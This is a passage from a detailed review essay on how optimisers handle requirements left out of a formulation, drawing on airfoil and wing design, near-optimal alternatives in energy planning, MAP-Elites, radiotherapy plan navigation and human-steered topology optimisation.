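where M is the Mach number, C_L the lift coefficient and C_D the drag coefficient. The optimiser could choose the speed, provided that M²·C_L, and so the weight the wing could carry, stayed constant. The first attempt failed. The optimiser chose high lift coefficients, up to 1.15, and again produced shock-free airfoils. The formulation omitted the drag that a real wing of finite length incurs by producing lift, because a two-dimensional simulation cannot calculate it. They added a term for it, κ·C_L², to C_D. With κ = 0.1 the optimiser accepted a weak shock, and the resulting airfoil had less drag than the starting one at every speed tested. With κ = 0.015, which represents a longer and narrower wing, the term was generally too small to have this effect.

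This work gives some support to both sides. A single well-chosen objective improved performance at many speeds that nobody had listed, and each evaluation took no more work than in a search at one fixed condition. But the first version of that objective also left something out, and the researchers needed to understand real wings to recognise and correct the omission.

### Optimising over a whole range

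A designer can also specify a range instead of a list of conditions. If speed may vary between M₁ and M₂, she minimises the expected drag,

∫ C_D(x, M)·p(M) dM, from M₁ to M₂,

where x is the design and p(M) is the probability density of flying at speed M. This bears directly on the enumeration argument, because one line of the formulation now covers infinitely many speeds. A complete list does not always need an entry for every item on it.

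A computer can still evaluate drag at only a finite number of speeds, so the optimiser may exploit the gaps between them. One way to prevent this, used by Huyse and Lewis, is to shift the sampled speeds at random before each step so that no gap stays in the same place for long. With four speeds and 20 variables, this method removed the dips in drag and gave the largest average drag reduction in Li and colleagues' comparison, 83%.

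Li and colleagues developed the other method, which works as follows:

1. Calculate the drag at each sampled speed and weight each speed by the inverse of its drag, so that equal percentage reductions count equally.
2. Using the gradients, find a change in shape that should reduce drag by the same percentage, such as 5%, at every sampled speed.
3. If several changes would do this, choose the smallest.
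4. Repeat until the optimiser can no longer make a worthwhile improvement at all the speeds together.

The method produced nearly the same airfoil with three, four or eight sampled speeds, and its surface was smooth. The m + 1 theorem does not apply because the weights change at every step. The preference for small changes also helps, and it rests on the openly stated assumption that the original airfoil is reasonable. In this respect the method resembles an impact penalty. But smoothness limited the drag reduction, which averaged only 70% with four speeds and was just 1.4% at one speed. The airfoil with dips at the four sampled speeds had lower drag across the whole range.

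Padula and Li tested the number of conditions more directly in *Options for Robust Airfoil Optimization Under Uncertainty*. They kept 20 variables and compared four sampled speeds with 21, the number the theorem requires. After 50 steps the two drag curves were very similar, so using 21 speeds gained very little on this problem, although it needed about five times as much computation. Random and fixed speeds also gave almost the same results.

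Specifying a range works only for quantities that someone has named. Li and colleagues treated speed as the only uncertain quantity and set no limit on the airfoil's thickness, so their result does not show how the airfoil would perform with a dirty surface or whether it could hold a spar. Drela thought the hollow in his six-condition airfoil was not an effect of sparse sampling, because away from the bumps his airfoils were converging on the same shape. If he was right, the hollow would have remained even if he had sampled a thousand lift coefficients.

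### A wing with 720 shape variables

If designers needed more sampled conditions than variables, optimising a whole wing would be almost impossible. In *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing Benchmark*, Lyu, Kenway and Martins optimised a wing for an aircraft about the size of a Boeing 777, using 720 shape variables and 769 constraints, 750 of which set a minimum thickness at different points on the wing.

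They began with a single flight condition. Drag fell by 8.5%, from 199.7 to 182.8 counts (one count is 0.0001 in drag coefficient). But the outer wing had a sharp front edge, which makes the air likely to separate in other conditions, and the wing tip was so thin that a real wing would need a much heavier structure. They wrote that the optimiser "exploits a weakness in the problem formulation". The long list of thickness limits had not prevented this, because each limit allowed the wing to shrink to 25% of its original thickness. Another constraint kept the total volume from falling, so the optimiser moved volume from the tip to the root.

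When they required the original thickness everywhere, drag rose by five counts. They expected the saving in structural weight to make up for this, but their model did not calculate weight. As in Drela's transonic example, thickness was a stand-in for strength, and the engineers had to judge how much was enough.

They then averaged drag over five conditions: normal cruise, 10% more and 10% less lift, and slightly higher and lower speeds. The theorem would require more than 700 conditions. Drag at normal cruise rose by about two counts compared with the single-condition wing, but performance at the other conditions improved significantly. The range of speeds and lifts over which the wing stayed within 1% of its best performance also grew. The front edge became less sharp, but they thought improving it further would require a low-speed condition.

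Comparing total variable counts exaggerates the contrast with Drela's airfoils. The wing's 720 variables are spread over 15 cross-sections, with 48 for each, whereas his six-condition airfoil used 90 for a single cross-section. His bumps also exploited a low-speed separation bubble, and he found much milder ones on the transonic airfoil. Still, five conditions were enough to produce a clearly better wing. This is evidence against the strong claim that an optimiser with hundreds of variables must ruin performance at any condition that wasn't sampled, but not against the enumeration argument itself, because the formulation still omitted low-speed flight and structural weight.

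The same study shows that using far fewer shape variables can sacrifice little of the drag reduction. Cutting the variables from 720 to 192 raised the optimized wing's drag by only 0.6 counts, compared with a total reduction of about 15 counts on the coarser mesh used for this test. Cutting them to 18 raised it by 5.4 counts. Drela's worry about a much poorer design therefore applied to 18 variables but hardly to 192. Lyu and colleagues measured these increases at a single flight condition, so they did not establish whether the simpler wings performed better at others.

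### Revising the list as the design changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer the most general version of the enumeration argument, and also a way to weaken it. Their model has an optimiser whose proxy ignores some attributes. They assume that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually makes it unachievable or undesirable, and that at least one ignored attribute can fall very low. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed proxy of this kind eventually brings the true value below any given level. If the optimiser must instead leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it is, a suitable proxy never improves at the expense of true value. If a person can replace the proxy at regular intervals, she can secure steady improvement by naming the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, provided the optimiser moves slowly and doesn't waste resources.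 Combining both measures, and always naming the attributes that currently matter most and least, leads to the best achievable state if the functions for value and resource use are also suitably smooth and curved. The person never has to write a complete list at once, but she does have to know how much each attribute matters at each stage, including those she has left out. The method therefore helps with requirements that are too many or too hard to specify at once, but not with requirements that haven't occurred to her.

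Drela revised his formulation in much the same way, by looking at each result and adding what was missing. He says that the right objective and constraints cannot be known at the outset "without an extensive experience base for closely related problems", which implies that an engineer with that experience may be able to write them down. His own problem has since become part of that experience. *ShapeBench* (2026), a collection of test problems for aerodynamic optimisers, includes the Daedalus airfoil with six lift targets and constraints on structure and pitching moment, and uses the DAE-11 as the expert design for comparison.

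Sharpe and Hansman report that their program can optimise an airfoil within seconds and nearly match an expert's design in shape and performance, provided the formulation includes both aerodynamic and other constraints. They also recommend analysis tools that slightly overestimate drag for shapes where the prediction is uncertain, because the optimiser then tends towards reasonable designs without a constraint against each unreasonable one. This protects against errors in the calculated drag, but it doesn't rule out a hollow that a covering cannot follow. They list nine groups of requirements for an airfoil, from stall behaviour to manufacturability, and call the list "non-exhaustive". They think optimisation often takes at least as much human expertise as shaping the airfoil by hand, and they recommend using the computed airfoils as starting points for an expert to refine.

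## Generating different designs that are nearly as good

An expert who refines a computed design has more to work with if the computer supplies several that differ. Modelling to generate alternatives (MGA) is a family of methods for producing them. The engineer accepts a small loss on the stated objective, called the slack, and searches among all feasible designs that satisfy

f(x) ≤ (1 + s)·f*,

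where f* is the best objective value and s is the slack. These designs form the near-optimal set. She looks for members of the set that differ greatly from one another, and she doesn't have to name the missing requirement. She relies on some of the alternatives happening to meet it, and on somebody recognising them.

With deflection limited to 6.5 mm, the lightest bracket is B, at 2.60 kg. A slack of 3% allows up to 2.68 kg, which includes E but not D. A slack of 5% allows up to 2.73 kg, which includes both. Even if nobody mentioned inspection or casting before the search, the engineer can then show B, D and E to the maintenance crew and the foundry, who will reject B and E and keep D.

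D is this close to the optimum only because she had already listed deflection. If she were minimising mass alone, the optimum would be A, at 2.00 kg, and she would need 35% slack to reach D. MGA therefore works best when the formulation already covers most of what matters.

*Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Brill, Chang and Hopkins, 1982) explains why this approach is useful in public planning. Many plans score almost equally on the modelled issues but specify very different decisions, and some may be much better on issues outside the model. Accepting slightly worse scores also lets a search return dominated designs such as D and E, which a Pareto search would discard.

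MGA may produce a design that meets an unlisted requirement, but it doesn't guarantee one. Suppose a tenth of the near-optimal set meets the requirement, and the engineer draws ten designs at random. The probability that at least one meets it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If only one design in a hundred meets it, the probability falls to about 10%. MGA methods are meant to improve on random draws by spreading the designs out.

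### Hop, Skip and Jump

Brill and colleagues called their method Hop, Skip and Jump (HSJ). DeCarolis, Babaee and colleagues (2019), in *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)*, describe its steps:

1. Find the best design by any method.
2. Add a chosen slack to the value of each objective, which gives a target Tⱼ for objective j.
3. Turn each target into a constraint.
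4. Replace the original objective with the sum of the decision variables that were above zero in earlier designs.
5. Solve the new problem, then repeat step 4 with the new design included.
6. Stop when the designs no longer change much.

The problem in step 4 is:

minimise p = Σ xₖ over all k in K, subject to fⱼ(x) ≤ Tⱼ for every j, with x in X.

K contains the variables that were above zero in earlier designs, and X contains the designs that meet the original constraints. Cost is now a constraint, and the new objective steers the search away from the variables in K.

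In an invented example, a town needs exactly 100 units of electricity. Wind costs 10.0 per unit, solar 10.3 and gas 10.4. The cheapest plan costs 1,000, so a 3% slack sets a budget of 1,030.

| Round | Quantity minimised | Wind | Solar | Gas | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cost | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | wind | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,030 |
| 3 | wind + solar | 25 | 0 | 75 | 1,030 |

If residents oppose wind turbines and the planner didn't know, the second plan solves the problem for 3% more. Because the model is linear, she can also mix the plans and stay within budget. Half wind and half solar, for example, costs 1,015. Brackets are harder to mix because a shape halfway between B and D could be weaker than either.

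A fourth round would minimise wind + solar + gas. That sum is always 100, so every plan within the budget ties and the search stalls. Van de Laar (2025) warns of this kind of stall in *Dominance-Aware Generation of Near-Optimal Alternatives in Energy System Models*. The thesis illustrates the near-optimal set with a small problem in which HSJ would stall at once: minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Both variables equal 0.25 at the optimum, so HSJ would next minimise their sum, which is the original objective, and find nothing new, even though a slack of 10% lets either variable range from 0.225 to 0.325.

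Brill and colleagues tried HSJ on a land-use problem from a regional planning commission. The plans it produced performed well on the stated objectives and had very different patterns of land use. DeCarolis and colleagues applied it to a model of US electricity and cars from 2015 to 2050. They fixed each technology's activity in 2015 at its level in an ordinary run, so that the model could not optimise a year that had already passed. A search for different designs can exploit gaps in a formulation, just as a search for low-cost designs can.

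### Closing in on the near-optimal set from both sides

HSJ does not measure how much of the near-optimal set it has missed. Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025), in *ORACLE*, developed a method that does. It keeps two regions, an inner one that lies inside the near-optimal set and an outer one that contains it:

1. Start the inner region with the cheapest plan and any other known near-optimal plans, together with all mixtures of them. Start the outer region with the known limits on each variable.
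2. Find the point in the outer region that is furthest from the inner region. Stop if the distance is below a chosen tolerance.
3. Otherwise, solve the full model to find the near-optimal plan closest to that point.
4. Add this plan to the inner region. If the point from step 2 was not itself near-optimal, cut it and everything beyond a flat boundary off the outer region. Return to step 2.

The distance in step 2 is

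d = max over z in the outer region of (min over y in the inner region of ‖z − y‖).

The true set lies between the two regions, so neither region's error can exceed d. The method requires a convex problem, in which any mixture of two near-optimal plans is also near-optimal.

Turan and colleagues tested ORACLE on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050, exploring the capacities of six electricity technologies. ORACLE reduced d to 1 GW in 30 rounds and to 0.1 GW in 144. None of the five older methods reached 1 GW in 200 rounds. Three that choose search directions largely at random reduced d from 40 GW to about 4.5 GW, while HSJ hardly reduced it. A planner using HSJ might have concluded that a system with a lot of wind power could not also have a lot of gas and solar, although ORACLE found a near-optimal plan with a lot of all three.

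This comparison favours ORACLE because ORACLE is designed to reduce d. The three random methods found inner regions about as large by volume as ORACLE's, but their main weakness was that they could not show how little remained to be found. HSJ did badly on both measures.

### How much a small slack allows

Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives*, gathered results from six studies of energy systems in Europe and the western United States. When plans could cost up to 2% more than the cheapest one, wind capacity could change by up to 47%, and solar capacity by up to 68%, of the cheapest plan's total renewable capacity. If the cheapest plan had 60 GW of wind and 40 GW of solar, a 47% change in wind would be 47 GW, enough to reduce it to 13 GW or raise it to 107 GW.

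The figures are extremes for one technology at a time. Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, point out that a near-optimal plan exists for every total between a technology group's minimum and maximum, but not for every way of making it up. Lombardi and colleagues similarly warn that the system may need either onshore or offshore wind, even if each can replace the other.

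This flexibility also weakens the case for choosing the optimum. Lombardi and colleagues argue that future technology costs are highly uncertain, and that a small error in estimating them could make a very different plan the cheapest.

MGA can work only if there is room to change a plan, but that room does not guarantee that any alternative meets a particular omitted requirement. There is some evidence on specific requirements. According to Lombardi and colleagues, the cheapest plans tend to crowd wind farms into the few windiest sites and include transmission lines that are mostly unused. Researchers have found very different plans that avoid such features for slightly more money. Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, also cite work by Sasse and Trutnevyte that used near-optimal plans to examine how cost trades off against fairness between regions.

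### The UK electricity system from 1990 to 2014

*Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) modelled a past period to see how far real decisions depart from a modelled optimum. The model, D-EXPANSE, chose which UK power stations to build in five steps of five years, meeting demand at the lowest total cost. Trutnevyte supplied historical demand and, where records existed, historical costs. She then used the same figures to price the power stations the UK actually built.

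The real system cost 16% more than the optimum at a discount rate of 3.5% a year, and 12% more at 8%. A higher discount rate gives later costs less weight. Trutnevyte repeated the comparison 500 times at each rate, randomly varying the costs, demand and some technology data. The gap was 13–23% at the lower rate and 9–17% at the higher one.

A positive gap is almost guaranteed, because the optimum is the cheapest path the model allows. The gap's causes are more informative than its existence. In the early 1990s companies built far more gas-fired power stations than the optimum contained, while the optimum had more coal and nuclear power. The model omitted a requirement that partly explains this difference. The regulator wanted new companies to enter a market that coal dominated, and it let electricity suppliers pass the cost of gas power on to customers, despite evidence that the new stations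 might cost more than the ones they replaced. Uncertain public support also delayed nuclear power.

But the model also had perfect foresight. It was given the rise in gas prices after 2000 and the fall in demand after 2008, which investors could not have known about in advance. A wrong forecast raises costs without satisfying anyone's requirement. The model left out climate policy, which encouraged renewable power after 2005, and external costs such as air pollution. By 2004 the gap was only about 5%, so most of it arose later, when higher gas prices, lower demand and climate policy could all have contributed.

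The study does not divide the 9–23% gap among these causes, so the figure does not measure the cost of the omitted requirements alone. A requirement that cost nothing to meet would also not show up in a cost gap. Lombardi and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people valued certain features more than the extra cost. That interpretation is fair for the part of the gap caused by competition policy, but not for the part caused by a rise in gas prices that investors did not foresee.

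Trutnevyte also generated 500 near-optimal scenarios at each discount rate, with the slack set to the largest gap found at that rate, 23% or 17%. The capacities of coal, gas, oil, nuclear power and imports varied by 10 to 40 GW. Nine scenarios chosen to differ from one another included one dominated by coal, one with a second rush to gas and several with wind farms. She concludes that near-optimal scenarios enclose the real transition better than the optimum does. For total cost, this was almost certain because she chose the slack after measuring the gap, which a planner in 1990 could not have done. She also accepts that only "sheer luck" would make one of the sampled scenarios match what happened.

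### Choosing the slack

Energy studies usually set the slack between 2% and 20%. For instance, *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) uses 10% of each import pathway's own lowest cost. Lombardi and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the values in this range is narrow. Trutnevyte cites interviews in Switzerland in which people said they would accept 30% higher costs for a system that served other goals, such as energy independence, though what they would actually pay may differ.

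If meeting a requirement worsens the objective by more than the slack, the search won't return a design that meets it. For example, if D weighed 2.80 kg, it would be 7.7% heavier than B. A search with a slack of 5% would then return only B and E, and the results would not show that a bracket meeting every requirement existed.

A large slack causes a different problem. A slack of 16% sets the mass limit at 3.02 kg, which admits C. C differs from B in mass and deflection far more than D does, so a search for the greatest difference in those quantities would return C first, even though C takes 7 hours to inspect. Lombardi and colleagues recommend stating the slack and testing smaller and larger values.

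Once someone has named a requirement, the engineer can check whether the slack is large enough to meet it. If planners believe that a technology is indispensable, Lombardi and colleagues suggest minimising its use within the budget. *Multi-objective near-optimal necessary conditions for multi-sectoral planning* (2023) credits Dubois and Ernst with the more general idea of a necessary condition, which every near-optimal solution meets. With a slack of 5%, for example, every near-optimal bracket bends at least 6.0 mm. A user who needs a bracket that bends no more than 5 mm therefore needs a larger slack or new candidates.

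The slack can also apply to a constraint. Deb and Guha (2025), in *Finding Multiple Alternate Solutions Using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, treat the total violation of negotiable limits as a second objective, so the user can see how much a small violation would improve the first objective before deciding whether to allow it.

### Deciding what counts as different

HSJ counts designs as different if different variables are above zero. This suits energy planning, where a variable is often the amount of one technology and can be zero, but not brackets, which always have some thickness. The engineer could instead maximise the distance between two designs' lists of dimensions, but she would have to decide how many millimetres of bolt movement count as much as one millimetre of thickness.

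Her choice affects which omitted requirements the alternative designs might meet. Lombardi and colleagues criticise conventional MGA for concentrating on totals, such as national wind capacity, when many disputes are about location. Two plans with the same total can put turbines in different places, and a search that varies only the total may miss one of them. The method in *What is redundant and what is not?* (2022) addresses this by giving each technology a separate variable in each location. It also pushes chosen technologies towards their minimum or maximum, because HSJ often fails to reach the extremes. Similarly, if inspection time depends on where the bolts are, the bracket engineer needs a search that varies their positions.

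The enumeration argument therefore still applies, but less strongly. She has to list the design decisions on which an unknown requirement might depend, rather than every requirement. This is easier because the formulation already contains those decisions as variables.

Computing limits prevent her from exploring all of them thoroughly. Turan and colleagues note that energy models typically have well over 100,000 variables and can take minutes to hours to solve, and each new alternative requires another solution. Some methods calculate the smallest convex region around the designs found so far, and the time this takes grows roughly as

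m^⌊n/2⌋,

where m is the number of designs, n is the number of explored variables, and the brackets mean rounding down. For 200 designs, going from four variables to eight raises this quantity from 40,000 to 1.6 billion. Turan and colleagues put the practical limit at about eight variables.

ORACLE avoids that calculation, but its search for the furthest point slows down as the inner region gains plans. Hajikazemi and Steinke prove that a furthest point always exists at a corner of the outer region, so checking the corners is enough. When they explored eight capacities in a model of European electricity, the original search took more than 8 hours in round 94, while theirs took at most 7 seconds in each of 247 rounds. The number of corners is the main limit on their method.

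A long list of alternatives is also hard to use. Van de Laar proposes treating each decision variable as an implicit objective and giving priority to alternatives that no other alternative dominates. If less investment counts as better, this repeats the mistake Brill warned about. A plan that invests slightly more in everything would get lower priority, but it might have the spare capacity to survive a power-station failure that nobody modelled.

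### Quality-diversity search

Deb and Guha also criticise methods that find alternatives one at a time. It is hard to know in advance which settings will make the next design different enough, and an error in one design can carry over to later ones. They prefer evolutionary algorithms that develop many designs together. Quality-diversity algorithms do this as well, but they define difference by measured features of the finished design. A well-known one is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015:

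1. Choose a few features, such as inspection time, and divide the range of each into intervals. The combinations of intervals form a grid of cells.
2. Create some random designs, calculate their features and objective values, and put each design in its cell. If two designs share a cell, keep the better one.
3. Pick a design from the grid and change it slightly at random.
4. Put the new design in its cell if the cell is empty or the new design beats the one there. Return to step 3.

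MAP-Elites doesn't require a slack value or a convex problem. It keeps the lightest bracket in each cell, so it can keep a design that MGA would exclude as too heavy. But someone has to choose the features beforehand and be able to calculate them for every design, so the search won't deliberately vary inspection time unless it is one of those features.

Even then, the algorithm can discard a design that meets an unnamed requirement if another design in the same cell scores better. Suppose the engineer keeps the deflection limit, minimises mass and uses inspection time as the only feature, with intervals of up to 2 hours, 2 to 6 hours, and more than 6 hours. B falls in the middle cell, C in the last, and D and E in the first. The algorithm keeps E because it is 50 g lighter, and discards D, the only bracket the users can accept. MGA with a slack of 5% admits D without anyone naming inspection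 or casting.

Splitting the first interval at 1 hour or adding castability as a second feature would keep D in the grid. But such changes make the grid grow quickly, and six features with ten intervals each give a million cells.

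## Letting a person choose among the candidates

Pareto searches, MGA and quality-diversity algorithms all return several designs, so somebody still has to pick one. That person may know things missing from the formulation, and how much of this she can use depends on when she gets involved.

An engineer may choose once from a finished set of designs. Looking at brackets B, D and E, she can pick D because she knows that inspections matter, without a formula for inspection time, but she can't pick a bracket that the search has already thrown away. She may instead steer the search as it runs, for example by pointing to a part of the bracket that worries her. This adds information about where the trouble is and can lead to designs that the finished set would not have contained. Or she may reject the result and add a requirement to the formulation. The requirement then applies to every later design,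 but she has to name the fault and find a way to calculate it.

### How a radiotherapy plan trades one dose against another

Radiotherapy planning is a good place to study such choices because physicians routinely approve computed plans. A machine aims beams at the tumour from several directions, and an optimiser sets the strength of each part of each beam. The beams also pass through healthy tissue, so raising the dose to the tumour usually raises the dose to the organs around it.

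*Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)* (Howard, Meara and colleagues, 2025) lists the dose goals for one kind of throat cancer. The tumour should receive 65 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) over 30 sessions, and nearby areas where cancer cells may have spread should receive 54 Gy. At least 98% of each of these targets should get at least 95% of its prescribed dose. The dose to the spinal canal must stay below 50 Gy, and the upper and middle muscles used in swallowing should average less than 50 Gy. Some of these organs touch or overlap a target, so a plan often cannot meet every goal.

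In the usual workflow, a treatment-planning specialist called a dosimetrist translates the physician's written prescription into objectives and runs the optimiser. According to *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017), conflicts between the goals may not become obvious until planning starts, so the prescription may not address them. In that case the dosimetrist settles them, and the physician often first sees the dose map when it arrives for approval.

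The optimiser may also put dose in tissue that no objective covers. *Automated IMRT planning with regional optimization using planning scripts* describes the standard response, in which planners draw dose-limiting rings and add objectives by trial and error until the hot and cold spots shrink. Müller and colleagues' template for prostate cancer includes such objectives from the start. It limits the dose in a 1 cm ring around the target to 3% above the prescription, and the dose in all other normal tissue to the prescription itself. Another objective is for the dose in normal tissue to fall from the prescribed level to zero within 1 cm.

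These catch-all terms weaken the enumeration argument because they protect tissue that nobody has named. But they treat all of it alike, so a muscle the patient needs for swallowing counts no more than the fat beside it. Howard and colleagues gave the swallowing muscles their own objectives because of DARS, a randomised trial in which patients reported better swallowing after treatment that spared these muscles. The trial's investigators concluded that sparing them should become standard care.

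### Choosing a plan with sliders

Radiotherapy planners call Pareto search multicriteria optimisation. Craft (2013), in *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning*, reviews a version called Pareto surface navigation, which lets physicians explore the trade-offs for each patient. In the commercial software that Howard and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. The planner selects N objectives, and the software calculates 3N + 1 plans spread over the Pareto front. With the 15 objectives in their study, that makes 46 plans.
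2. The software displays a slider for each objective. Moving a slider mixes the calculated plans in different proportions and immediately updates the dose map and the range left on the other sliders.
3. The user can lock a goal so that later moves can't violate it.
4. When she is satisfied, the software converts the mixture into a plan the machine can deliver and recalculates the dose.

Mixing plans works because doses are additive. If one plan gives a salivary gland an average of 32 Gy and another gives it 24 Gy, an equal mixture gives it 28 Gy. The user can therefore choose from many more plans than the software has calculated.

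The physician judges which trade-offs are acceptable for this patient, such as how much coverage at the edge of the target she would give up to protect the rectum. She doesn't have to state them as numbers.

### Navigated plans compared with other plans

*New Directions and Clinical Applications of Multicriteria Optimization* (Craft, 2010) reports an early comparison of navigation with a clinic's usual planning method, for five patients with brain tumours and five with pancreatic tumours. Planning took about 15 minutes with navigation and 2 to 3 hours with the usual method. The navigated plans were "almost always preferred", and the rest were considered neither better nor worse. But the two methods used different companies' software and different rules for choosing beam directions, and Craft does not mention any blinding. The preference may therefore be partly due to the software, or to physicians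 recognising plans they had made themselves.

A later study of stomach cancer, *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, found a smaller but still large reduction in active planning time. The median was 37.3 minutes with multicriteria optimisation and 90.8 minutes with single-criterion optimisation. Both methods produced plans that met the clinical requirements for every patient.

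Müller and colleagues tested more directly whether it matters who chooses the plan. Dosimetrists had already used multicriteria software to make plans for 12 brain and 10 prostate cases. Physicians who had treated these patients then navigated to their own plans, using the same beam directions. Two weeks later, the physicians compared the two plans for each patient without knowing which was which. A second physician, who had not navigated any plans, also judged the prostate cases.

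| Cases and judge | Preferred the physician's plan | Preferred the dosimetrist's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, navigating physician | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Prostate, navigating physician | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Prostate, second physician | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The physicians chose the dosimetrists' plans over their own more often than not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even with the brain and prostate cases combined, a split as uneven as 12 to 5 would occur by chance about one time in seven. The physicians also considered every plan acceptable, and most of their preferences were slight. Still, the result does not support the idea that physicians prefer the plans they make by moving the sliders themselves.

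The physicians and dosimetrists wanted different things. In the prostate cases, physicians reduced the high doses to the rectum and bladder and accepted poorer coverage of the target's margin. In the brain cases, they accepted a higher maximum dose to the brainstem. A dosimetrist's choice is therefore an imperfect substitute for a physician's, even if neither is clearly better.

Physicians spent an average of 10 minutes navigating each prostate plan and 16 minutes on each brain plan. Müller and colleagues estimate that the new workflow would leave physicians' time unchanged for prostate cases and cut it by about 30% for brain cases, with larger savings for dosimetrists. These estimates are rough because they timed the navigation but took the times for the usual workflow mainly from staff interviews.

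Novices may also be able to choose well among the candidates. Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners*, had two oncologists rate plans for 20 head and neck patients without knowing how each had been made. They concluded that less experienced planners could produce high-quality plans with the multicriteria software. If so, some of the benefit comes from the search rather than the chooser's expertise.

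Howard and colleagues replanned treatment for ten throat-cancer patients. The original plans came from an automated program that predicts achievable doses from earlier patients' plans, with objectives for the swallowing muscles added by hand. Navigation reduced the average dose to the upper and middle swallowing muscles by 2.0 Gy and to the lower ones by 3.4 Gy. The number of patients within the limit rose from six to eight for the upper and middle muscles, and from one to three for the lower ones. In exchange, the dose became less even, and coverage of the 54 Gy target fell slightly short in three patients.

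These gains may make little difference to patients. The DARS trial cut the median doses to the same muscles by 7.5 and 21.4 Gy, and its patients' swallowing scores improved by 7.2 points, less than the 10 points the investigators were looking for. Howard and colleagues also excluded nine patients whose original plans already met the limits, so the average gain across all patients would probably be smaller. No oncologist reviewed the new plans.

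The brainstem had a dose limit but no slider. The highest dose to it, measured over the most exposed cubic centimetre, rose by an average of 3.4 Gy but stayed well within the limit in every patient. One would expect such a rise when a quantity has spare margin and nobody is trying to improve it.

It is less clear how much a person adds to a fully automated method. Howard and colleagues cite two studies, led by Voet and Biston, of programs that work down a ranked list of goals and return a single plan without navigation. These programs reduced the dose to swallowing structures by 3.3 Gy and 2.9 Gy, about as much as navigation did. The methods can't be ranked from these figures because the patients and comparison plans differed, but the results suggest that much of the gain comes from listing the muscles among the goals and optimising well. However, *Effectiveness of Multi-Criteria Optimization-based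 Trade-Off exploration in combination with RapidPlan* (Miguel-Chumacero, Currie and colleagues, 2018) compared several workflows on 20 head and neck cases and, according to Howard and colleagues' summary, found that adding navigation to automated planning spared organs better than automated planning alone.

### Steering a search as it runs

Choosing from a finished set works only if the set contains a good design. Structural engineers have developed ways to intervene earlier. Ha and Carstensen (2023), in *Human-Informed Topology Optimization*, interrupt a topology optimisation and ask the engineer what she thinks of it:

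1. The software maximises stiffness for 50 steps, by which time the main members are visible.
2. The engineer draws an ellipse around anything that concerns her and sets a larger minimum member size inside it.
3. The software starts again from an even spread of material, using the new sizes. Carrying on from the interrupted design did not work well, because the optimiser had already settled near one layout and could not leave it.
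4. The engineer can repeat the process.

When an engineer raises the minimum size around a thin member, the optimiser may thicken the member, merge it with a neighbour or remove it. In one example, the engineer circles a thin member in a beam and doubles the minimum size there. The optimiser removes the member, and compliance rises by about 4%.

The engineer doesn't have to explain her concern or turn it into a formula. This is an advantage over a penalty or a constraint, since an engineer can often recognise a weak spot more easily than she can define weakness. In an article from MIT, Carstensen gives "I'm not a fan of this region" as an example of what a user might tell the program.

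Ha and Carstensen test the method on buckling, the sudden sideways bending of a member under compression. A search for stiffness alone does not account for buckling. The engineer circles the compressed member of a short cantilever and asks for thicker material there.

| Design | Compliance (lower is stiffer) | Buckling load factor (higher is better) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness only | 11.08 | 0.004 | not given |
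| Engineer thickens one region | 18.86 | 0.01 | 20 minutes |
| Optimiser maximises buckling load | 11.32 | 0.02 | 420 minutes |

The engineer's intervention more than doubled the buckling load in 20 minutes on an ordinary laptop, but it raised compliance by 70%. When buckling was made the objective, the optimiser produced a much better cantilever, with twice the engineer's buckling load and only 2% more compliance than the stiffest design. Steering was a quick way to address a requirement missing from the objective, but Ha and Carstensen recommend the full optimisation whenever an engineer has the time, computing power and training for it.

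They also warn that poor input can make a design worse and that choosing the right region is not always easy. They suggest showing the user the stresses, the buckling shape or a simulation of manufacture. But somebody then has to decide which properties to display and write code to calculate them, so the only work the engineer avoids is choosing a weight or a limit for each one.

*HiTop 2.0* (Schiffer, Ha and Carstensen, 2023) extends the method to maximum as well as minimum member sizes, and shows users dealing with vibration, stress and energy absorption while the stated objective is still stiffness. *TO-Agents* (2026) reviews other ways to guide the optimiser, including drawings, virtual reality and preset patterns of holes. There is practical demand for such tools. Surveys cited in *AI-Guided Human-In-the-Loop Inverse Design of High Performance Engineering Structures* (2026) found that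 engineers are willing to use automated design but are put off by the time it takes, the learning curve and methods that seem "too black-box".

There is little evidence that these tools help working engineers. Ha and Carstensen present worked examples but no trial with independent users. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), which connects language models to a topology optimiser, measures response times but leaves usability to a future study with participants.

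### Energy plans and the people affected by them

Energy planners have begun to let people both choose among candidate plans and steer the search for new ones. Lombardi and colleagues describe a process in which a model first generates a varied set of near-optimal plans. Policymakers, companies and residents explore these with sliders or decision trees. Their reactions then guide a second search towards the kinds of plan that interest them. Finally, the group looks for a plan that everyone can accept.

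The second search can use preferences that emerge only after people see the first set of candidates, which weakens the enumeration argument. A resident may never have thought about where transmission lines should go until she sees a plan that runs one past her village. She can then object, and the planners can search again.

Lombardi and colleagues cite pilot studies with real stakeholders as evidence that letting a person choose among the candidates is feasible and valuable to the people involved. Several of the reviewers ran those studies, and they call for more, and more varied, field trials. The pilots reasonably support the method, but they do not show how often it uncovers a requirement that planners would otherwise have missed.

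### Faults that the chooser cannot see

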